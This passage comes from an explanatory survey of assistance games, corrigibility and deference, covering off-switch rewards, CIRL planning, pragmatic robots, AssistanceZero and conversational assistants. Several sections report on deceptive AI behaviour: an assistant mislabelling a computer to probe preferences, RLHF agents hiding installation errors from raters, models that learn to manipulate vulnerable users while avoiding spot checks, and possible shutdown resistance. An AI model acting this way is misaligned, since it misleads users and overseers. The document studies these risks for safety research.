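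This seems benign. A person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, since everything left on it works. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally: some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy rather than its single actions. Even single acts of interference become unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely. In one such example, logging is switched off on a remote machine, and the best assistant switches it back on so that the person can see whether an installation failed. (Training on human ratings can instead reward a model for hiding the error.)

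Another reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person has to choose between two computers in a cluster, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for the person between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips, and it doesn't know which they prefer. So it falsely labels one of the two ordinary computers as a graphics machine and watches which one they pick.

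This is much harder to excuse. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. But few users know that policy, and those who trust the label will be wrong about the computer they are using. The incentive to interfere disappears if people can state their preferences, although Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be a nuisance.

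The third reason is to prevent mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the better setting and how much better it is, while a short summary leaves out the amount. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person earns 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. The gain is small and comes from a peculiarity of the model, in which people choose more carefully when they think more is at stake. The summary helps because it hides when the choice is unimportant. Real people may well prefer a summary because it is shorter, but the calculation doesn't include that.

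Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other for some of them and can hide products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five, even though it saw its number for only two. A random choice is worth 1.00 on average, while the one product the assistant leaves is worth about 1.21. But someone who reliably picks the product that looks best gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, so an assistant that underestimated this person and left only one product would make them worse off. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes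 and letting them override it.

### Questions a person cannot answer

All these people could have used the missing information if they had received it. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of the paper on interference, considers a gap that information would not close. He compares a very advanced AI asking people for feedback with someone asking their dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park first. But it has never been abroad, and even after the move it will barely understand what happened, let alone what the alternative was.

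This undermines two of the remedies above. Free communication restores deference only if the person can understand the messages. Tong's operator can learn from a fallen stack without knowing about brackets, but the dog cannot tell from the move whether it was a mistake. The off-switch theorem offers no protection either, because the machine learns nothing about the action's value from a decision made without understanding.

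Assistance games offer a partial answer. A considerate owner who knows that their dog dislikes heat and loves long walks can work out whether it would like Japan without needing its opinion. A machine could similarly combine what it has learned about people's preferences from simpler choices with its own knowledge of the consequences. But then nobody could catch its mistakes, and some of what people would care about in a very unfamiliar future may never have affected their choices. People also have options that dogs lack, such as asking for an explanation or having another machine check the plan. The analogy doesn't show how much these would help.

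Conitzer also discusses a "shutdown safety valve", which would switch an AI off automatically once it became dangerously capable. Nobody would need to understand the AI's plans, but by then it might be able to resist being switched off.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi's five-part ranking is meant to make the machine defer whatever each side knows. Each part is a separate reward, in descending order of weight:

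| Reward | How the assistant earns or loses it |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals are |
| The task | The ordinary payoff, which must stay between −B and B |

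The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for breaking a rule above it. In the file-deletion game, B is 5. If deference has a weight of 24 and the task a weight of 1, acting without permission lowers the sum by 48, far more than any task payoff could offset.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable game, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then to pursue the task. This holds however the information is divided and however often the person errs, so informing the person can no longer reduce deference. The result about waiting is unsurprising, since the design rewards the assistant for waiting, but it doesn't depend on the assistant being uncertain, so it still holds when the assistant becomes confident, rightly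 or wrongly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original theorem applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

The drawback is that the assistant must ask even when acting alone would be better. If it can't explain itself in the file-deletion game, the payoff falls from 7/4 to 1. Nayebi's assistant can send messages, and the task reward gives it a reason to say which code it has, which would bring the payoff to 2. But it must still ask about everything, and the model ignores the demands this places on people's attention. Constant asking also makes a request useless as a warning. Tong's operator could learn of the hazard from a request only because the robot would not have asked if there were no hazard, so here every warning has to come from the messages. The truthfulness reward does not require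 the assistant to volunteer anything, and the assistant can remove versions from a list without making a false statement.

The guarantees weaken when the assistant has to learn these rewards from data. In a single round, the probability of a breach grows at most in proportion to the error in the learned rewards. But the theorem uses the largest error across all possible situations, so the rewards must be nearly right even in situations that never came up in training. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough cases. That problem is still large, because people need an off switch most in situations nobody foresaw.

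Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves, but only under very restrictive conditions. One safety margin, which cannot exceed the weight on low impact, must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. That sum is more than four times the weight on low impact, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only an assistant that values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The guarantee that people benefit overall also requires the average task payoff in every safe situation to equal B, the maximum, and even then it allows no error in the learned rewards.

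Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that a hacker has modified, will ever break these rules. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if a given program eventually stops, and no algorithm can predict whether every program will stop. However, it is feasible to check whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* takes a middle course by ranking only the shutdown instruction above everything else. The assistant stays uncertain about the rest, so it can still judge when an ordinary question is worth asking.

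Nayebi shows that an assistant can meet all the shutdown requirements and still do harm on average. He rules this out for a single round by assuming that switching off is harmless on average and that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they stop any action that looks worse than switching off, given what they have seen and been told. Tong's operator is vigilant but would still approve the grab unless the robot mentioned the bracket. Someone who cannot understand a proposal at all can be vigilant only by refusing it, which keeps them safe but gives up any benefit from the machine's greater knowledge.

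## Computing the best joint behaviour and agreeing on it

The file-deletion game is small enough to solve by hand. The person has four possible policies (yes or no for each version) and the assistant has nine, so there are only 36 pairs to check. As games get larger, the number of pairs grows far too fast to check them all. Even when a computer can find the best pair, the person still has to carry out their own policy in that pair, and they may not know what it is.

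### One planner instead of two

Planning for two players who see different things is hard in general, and the standard algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that an assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing hidden from either player and it never changes.

Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for every possible θ. The person looks up their own θ and acts. The coordinator sees the action and updates the probabilities of θ by Bayes' rule. This leaves a single decision-maker facing a hidden quantity, which is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Its best policy yields the best pair of policies for the original game. The assistant doesn't need to remember the whole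 history, because the current state and its probabilities over θ are enough.

The difficulty is that a person with |A_H| actions has |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, so the coordinator must choose among |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| combinations at every step. In the paperclips example, the person has only three options, but dividing θ into 100 values gives 3^100 rules, or about 5 × 10^47.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. Planning algorithms usually work backwards from the end of the game, using the Bellman update to compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. At each step, the planner therefore already knows how the assistant would respond to anything the person might do. A person who knows θ would pick the action that leads to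 the best outcome, so the planner can compute that one action and ignore the rest:

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_v(a_H)(s′)

Here the sum runs over next states s′, and s includes the person's θ. In the plan σ, the assistant does a_R now and, after seeing the person do a_H, continues with the plan v(a_H). The planner chooses among only |A_R| actions at each step, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. The update also works for people who make mistakes if the planner replaces the maximum with an average that weights each of the person's actions by its probability under, for example, the Boltzmann model.

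They tested the method on a cooking game. The person wants one of several recipes, and the assistant does not know which. At each step both can add one ingredient or nothing, and they earn 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, each player has three actions:

| Possible recipes | Combinations per step, standard method | Time, standard method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
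| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The largest game solved had about 10 billion states.

Assistance games are still hard to solve in general. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had derived a similar update for Boltzmann-rational people. They note that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time. Larger systems such as AssistanceZero use approximate solutions.

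### What waiting means

In one of Malik and colleagues' games, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat. In the best pair of policies, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Adding bread would be progress towards the sandwich, but soup needs bread too, so the assistant wouldn't know which dish the person wanted. The best pair always makes the right dish in these games, while an assistant that uses ordinary IRL fails up to half the time.

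Fisac and colleagues describe a kitchen where the choice is between soup and salad, and the assistant initially expects salad. A person who waits in this kitchen wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. In the other kitchen, waiting means the person does not want soup. Both meanings follow from the mathematics, but a cook who has not done the calculation cannot know which applies.

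In a game with four recipes and a person with β = 5, Fisac and colleagues' human-robot pair made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. Such gains depend on the person knowing to teach the robot. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the success rate was above 90% when the person taught, even if they made mistakes. It fell to about 70% when the person acted rationally but as if alone, and to about 40% when they acted as if alone and also made mistakes.

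Sometimes even a perfect calculation does not determine what an action means. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button, and the robot then fetches a red or a blue object. The person could press the button that matches the object they want, or the opposite one, and either code works perfectly if the robot expects it. If the person and the robot use different codes, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. Fisac and colleagues expect people to converge on matching colours, which game theorists call a focal point, although the reward function does not favour that code.

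Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their best pair is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. They call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the coordination problem to later work.

### Conventions among people and programs

The philosopher David Lewis called the missing ingredient a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Researchers often study conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and they lose a life when one of them plays a card that does not fit.

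Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each played card was to fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, while pairs of simple rule-based programs failed 0.6 points more often. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

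The same study paired people with one of three programs in card games. People played cards of similar literal risk (38–41%) whichever partner they had, but they failed 14.4% of the time with the best partner and 34.4% of the time with the one that chose its hints without reasoning about intent. People seem to read intentions into a partner's hints whether or not the partner put them there, which is a risk to consider when designing assistants.

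Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop private conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one kitchen in a version of Overcooked, programs trained this way averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with programs from separate runs of the same training. Chirra and colleagues instead asked language models to write the players as ordinary code, with the stated aim of working with partners they had never met. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own copies and 137 with those from other runs. In Hanabi, the models could also turn a written description of human players' conventions into working code.

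This is encouraging for assistants, because current models seem able to find conventions that a stranger would also find. However, their partners were all programs, including bots trained on records of human games. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested its method with people in two Overcooked kitchens, and found that training with varied partners in varied kitchens worked better than earlier methods.

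People could also just say "soup". The cooking games don't allow this because they are meant to represent wishes that people can't put into words. For wishes people can express, ordinary language removes much of the problem because it is a convention both sides already share.

### Guessing wrong about the person

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when an assistant can't be sure whether a person is teaching it. A *literal* assistant assumes that the person acts as if alone, while a *pragmatic* assistant assumes that the person is teaching a literal assistant.

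In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If people don't mind the grass being walked on, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone use the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that it is forbidden.

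The difference matters if the robot can ask. Let a question cost 0.1 and acting on a wrong belief cost 1. The literal robot asks whenever it sees someone on the pavement, and the pragmatic robot never asks. Their average losses are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 0.05 | 0 |
| Person acts as if alone | 0.075 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. The proof takes three steps:

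- The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a teaching person, so with that person it does at least as well as the literal assistant.
- A teaching person chooses actions with the literal assistant in mind, so with that assistant they do at least as well as a literal person.
- The literal assistant is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so the pragmatic assistant can do no better with them.

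A robot that wrongly expects to be taught therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects not to be taught. The theorem isn't enough to decide which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot, which expects to be taught, has the lower average loss only if more than 78% of people teach.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants earned money only for their own walk. Others were told that a learner would see their walk and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. Each algorithm had to work out which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic algorithm did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal algorithm did with people who were teaching.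 More surprisingly, the literal algorithm did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach.

Part of the reason seems to be that people who try to teach don't always follow the pedagogic model, which was the better description of only 70% of those paid to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic algorithm's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal algorithm's hardly changed. The pragmatic algorithm would still have been more accurate at 90%, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the algorithm a model that predicted their walks better made no difference, which is another case of better prediction without better inference. Milli and Dragan suggest working on machines that are easier to teach.

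### A chain of four players

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers that a literal assistant can leave people with no way to get what they want. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced one loses 1.

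Someone who wants A and ignores the robot always places their block at the side. Someone who wants B can start with either, so they place it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, then after seeing a block placed at the side a literal robot believes in A with probability

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is an upper limit even if the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational. With b = 0.25, the probability of A rises only to 0.4, so the robot still thinks B is more likely, places its block on top, and completes B. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot is certain that they want B and completes it from the side. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A gets B whatever they do.

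The remedy is a chain of imagined players, each of which reasons about the one before:

1. H0, the literal person, builds as if alone.
2. R1, the naive robot, assumes that it is watching H0.
3. H2, the teaching person, chooses a block by predicting how R1 will respond.
4. R3, the interpreting robot, assumes that it is watching H2.

R3 is the pragmatic assistant again, and it is the only one that anybody builds. The others exist only in its calculations.

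H2 expects R1 to choose with some Boltzmann noise. Let R1's β be 1 and b be 0.25. After a block at the side, R1 adds another at the side with a probability of 40%, and after a block on top it adds another on top 12% of the time. The teaching person's options are then worth:

| | Place at the side | Place on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Person wants B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

So H2 places the block at the side for A and on top for B. R3 works this out too, takes a block at the side to mean A, and completes the right shape every time. This works only because R1's choices are noisy. If R1 always took its best guess, both options would be worth the same to H2 under either goal, so H2's choice would not reveal the goal.

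The person must also be fairly reliable. If R3 assumes that H2 has a β of 5, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.86. With a β of 1, the probability rises only to 0.40, which is no higher than the literal robot can reach.

One round of this reasoning solves the entire game if the game is "action-separable". This means that no two goals share a best teaching action, and that each of these actions, followed by the right response, leads to the same total reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot is then certain of the goal after one move, and no pair of policies can do better. The algorithm that checks these conditions and finds the policies takes time proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, rather than exponential time.

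Many games fail the test. The paperclips game fails because the person gives up 0.02 to send the right signal when θ = 0.49. The two-button game also fails. If neither button has any effect of its own, H0 presses them at random, so R1 learns nothing and H2 has no reason to prefer either one. The chain can build a convention only from differences that already exist in the task. Cases where an action narrows down the goal without fully identifying it are left to future work.

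Milli and Dragan's ordering still holds in the block game. With b = 0.25, the average rewards are:

| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Person acts as if alone | 1.50 | 1.25 |

R3 does worse with people who aren't teaching, because half of those who want B place their first block at the side and get A. But they can avoid this next time by placing it on top, whereas with R1 the people who want A have no remedy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that this control over the outcome is worth having whether or not the robot's model of the person is accurate. That seems right for a machine that people use often enough to learn how it responds, and much less so for one they use once. In this example, R3 also has the higher average once a third of people teach.

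Nobody has tested the block-building robot with people. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, and found some signs that people do teach a robot when they work with it.

### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly might learn to coordinate without deriving the same solution in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a repeated game with T rounds. In each round, the assistant responds to the person's action without seeing their current objective, and then both see a reward between 0 and 1.

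The paper compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Its measure, "assistance regret", takes 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's total reward and subtracts the total reward the players received. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the players' average reward per round eventually reaches at least about 63% of that pair's average.

The paper gives one algorithm for the person and another for the assistant under which regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code in which a string of the person's actions spells out a new policy for the assistant, regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T. Whether any algorithms can reach √T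 without a code is an open question.

For example, a person might have five call buttons and an assistant might offer ten services. An assistant policy assigns one service to each button, creating a menu of five items, and the person presses whichever button suits them best that day. With ten possible objectives, there are almost a trillion pairs of policies (5^10 × 10^5). But the menu's value has a helpful property called submodularity, meaning each extra item adds less the longer the menu already is.

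The 63% comes from this property. Suppose each service satisfies some wishes and not others. A simple method adds services to the menu one at a time, each time choosing the one that satisfies the most unmet wishes. Each addition closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap to the best possible five-item menu, so after five additions at most (4/5)^5, or 33%, of the gap is left. With more buttons, this figure rises towards 1/e, or 37%, so the method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

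To coordinate, the person and the assistant need different kinds of algorithm. The person's algorithm plans a pair of policies, one for each of them, but rarely changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm adapts quickly to whatever the person is currently doing. Almost any standard learning method that can adapt this way will work for the assistant, and the only information it needs is which actions the assistant has taken and what rewards it has seen.

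Probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game. Choosing the five services that satisfy the most wishes is an example of the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. The paper shows that an efficient learning algorithm that guaranteed a larger share could solve Feige's hard cases. RP would then equal NP, so fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge range of problems that appear intractable, which few computer scientists believe. This limit applies to the worst case, so an algorithm may do much better in a typical game.

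The guarantee may also be meaningless for a very long time. With five buttons and ten services, and if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the T^(3/4) bound becomes meaningful only after about 20 trillion rounds, and the √T bound after about 700 million. The paper acknowledges that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real performance could be far better.

The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. The sets of objectives and actions must be finite. The objective may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. In a game with five signals and six objectives, an adversary that chose each round's objective in response to what the players had done could limit them to a reward of one half per round, while the best fixed pair would earn at least five sixths. Real preferences aren't adversarial, but they do change in response to what a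 machine has done, as Bob's did after his first conspiracy theory.

The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which it usually can't. A rating from the person could replace the reward, but this would bring back the problems of RLHF.

Finally, the person must follow their half of the procedure, which means solving an optimisation problem over entire menus and sticking to the result. Software could do this for them, but only if they told it their objective in every round, in which case they could tell the assistant directly.

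## Software assistants trained on larger games

An engineer who can't expect people to follow an algorithm can instead build a model of their behaviour, hold it fixed, and look for the assistant that works best with it. This gives up on finding the best possible pair of policies, but leaves only the assistant to train. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, applied this approach to a far larger assistance game than anyone had tackled before.

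### Building houses in Minecraft

In one assistance game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, and the two cannot talk. At each step, each of them can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They gain a point for a change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose a point for a change in the wrong direction. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

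With the human model fixed, the game becomes a POMDP in which the blueprint is the hidden quantity. This POMDP is too large for exact methods, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained neural networks. They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO failed to produce a useful assistant. A simulated person completed 70.8% of the house alone and 71.6% with the assistant, using about 200 actions either way, and the assistant itself contributed 0% of the house.

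The likely reason is that guessing lowers the reward at first. A block that is right with probability p adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the reward on average, so building helps only if the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so PPO trains it to leave the blocks alone before it has learned to predict the house. The reward is also noisy, because much of it depends on what the person does.

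After extensive tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero separates the prediction from the choice of action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero has a network that estimates both. From the history of the game so far, the network produces:

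- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- the probability of each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The search uses these to imagine how the game might continue:

1. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples the person's action from the network's prediction.
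3. It works out the result and scores it by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, estimates the remaining reward there, and credits the total to the actions that led to it.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested actions better match the search's choices, and its predictions better match the actual house, the person's actions and the rewards.

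The network makes a separate prediction for each of the 1,100 positions, so it uses 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10^400 possible houses. These are enough to score any single block, because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block. Separate predictions can't express the belief that two walls will be made of the same material when that material is still unknown. But once the person has laid the first bricks, the network can revise its predictions for both walls.

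With the same simulated person as before, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search is mainly useful for training the network. Without the network's memory, the assistant contributed nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a separate test, penalising the network for departing from its earlier predictions raised the assistant's share of the house from 18% to 25%.

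### Choosing the simulated person

The assistant can only be as good as the human model it practises with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one of them with enough randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of real people. The other three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those that the imitation model considers likely. The imitation and piKL models came in three versions, trained on people building alone, people building with a human assistant, or both. The table shows the versions trained on both:

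| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the action a person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The reward-maximising models therefore predict people's actions very poorly, and they also build much too fast. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate over a long session and it falls behind.

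The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Training with the reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, and training with piKL produced the best. The model that best predicted people's actions was again not the most useful for training, although very poor predictors also produced poor assistants. When paired with the piKL model in the table, the final assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

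### Tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two that they trained in roughly the way companies train language models. The first learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed. It works like autocomplete, acting when it is confident about what the person would do next. The researchers made the second by fine-tuning the first to imitate an expert human assistant. Working with the simulated person, the first built 2.3% of the house and the second built 2.9%.

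In the human study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. With AssistanceZero they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone.

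Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built something wrong and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it would remove the other wrong blocks itself. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but one would expect it from an assistant that treats a person's actions as evidence about a shared goal. It is probably the best practical support so far for the idea behind assistance games.

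The comparison with imitation is less impressive than the ratings suggest. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise with the simulated person for as long as the researchers liked. The study also didn't include an assistant trained by RLHF. Raters would have had to compare single actions, such as a step to the left and a step up, and it is unclear how anyone could judge which is more helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues note that in language models, imitation alone often comes close to RLHF, but their study can't show that assistance games are better than RLHF.

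The data on human behaviour came from 18 sessions with five people, so the model may not represent other players well. A bigger limitation is that the researchers supplied the goals. During training, the program had the true blueprint for every practice house and could score every block exactly. The test houses were new but came from the same collection. Nobody has a similar collection of people's goals in life, or even of their goals for handling email.

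### How RLHF can reward deception

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to use assistance games to train language models, partly because RLHF rewards what raters approve of, which may not be what they want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where raters see only part of what a model did. In its examples, an agent runs commands on a user's computer and the rater sees only a log.

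Suppose an installation works 60% of the time and prints an error message when it fails. If raters give 1 to a clean log and 0 to an error, an agent that leaves the messages visible scores 0.6 on average, while one that discards them scores 1.0 for the same work. Raters who suspected this trick could mark down clean logs, but Lang and colleagues show that RLHF will teach the agent to hide its errors if raters think such hiding is unlikely enough. An agent may also fail in the opposite way, producing detailed logs that the user doesn't want because raters would otherwise underestimate its work.

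Ratings from users create similar incentives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise these users and behaved well with everyone else. Spot checks could miss this. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them.

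In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants rather than on what they can see, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding an error. But computing that reward during training requires knowing what the person wants, which is easy in Minecraft because the blueprint specifies it.

### Conversation as an assistance game

For conversation, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the blueprint with a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who knows the description, and the assistant has to work it out from the user's messages. At the end, another language model judges from the description whether the assistant completed the task. The score depends on the whole conversation, so the assistant has a reason to ask questions. It also has less reason to fool the user, because the judge would still give it a low score if the task were incomplete. For programming,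 the description could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

This makes deception harder but does not remove the incentive to deceive. The assistant still learns to raise a judge's score, and any error the judge misses earns a reward. The written description will also leave things out. If it specifies a working program but does not mention the user's other files, an assistant that deletes those files may still get full marks.

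Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat conversation as an assistance game without training a new model. Their method, REVOIR, is the question-asking assistant described earlier, and it also takes into account whether the user can correct it afterwards.

For example, suppose someone asks for the capital of Georgia, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they mean the country. A right answer is worth 1, and an exchange of question and answer costs the user 0.2. If the assistant gets only one attempt, answering is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.2, answering immediately is worth

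0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94,

so it should just answer. But if the wrong guess would do damage worth 1, as it might if the assistant were booking a flight, acting immediately is worth only 0.64 and the assistant should ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, than any other method tested. When no corrections were possible, a method that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty was about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one model it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do, so asking about it wastes the user's time.

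Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not make them better at asking for clarification. Above a low level of reasoning effort, they asked for very little, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they had interpreted it.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless alone but valuable when combined with a second. In addition, all its users were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is good but leaves plenty of room for real people to behave differently.

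### Simulated users

Researchers can simulate a user by asking a language model to play one, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users. A model trained to be helpful writes clear, complete requests, while real users reveal what they want gradually and often put little effort into their messages. The researchers instead trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. When it played the user in coding and maths tasks, the success rate of GPT-4o, a leading assistant of 2024, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

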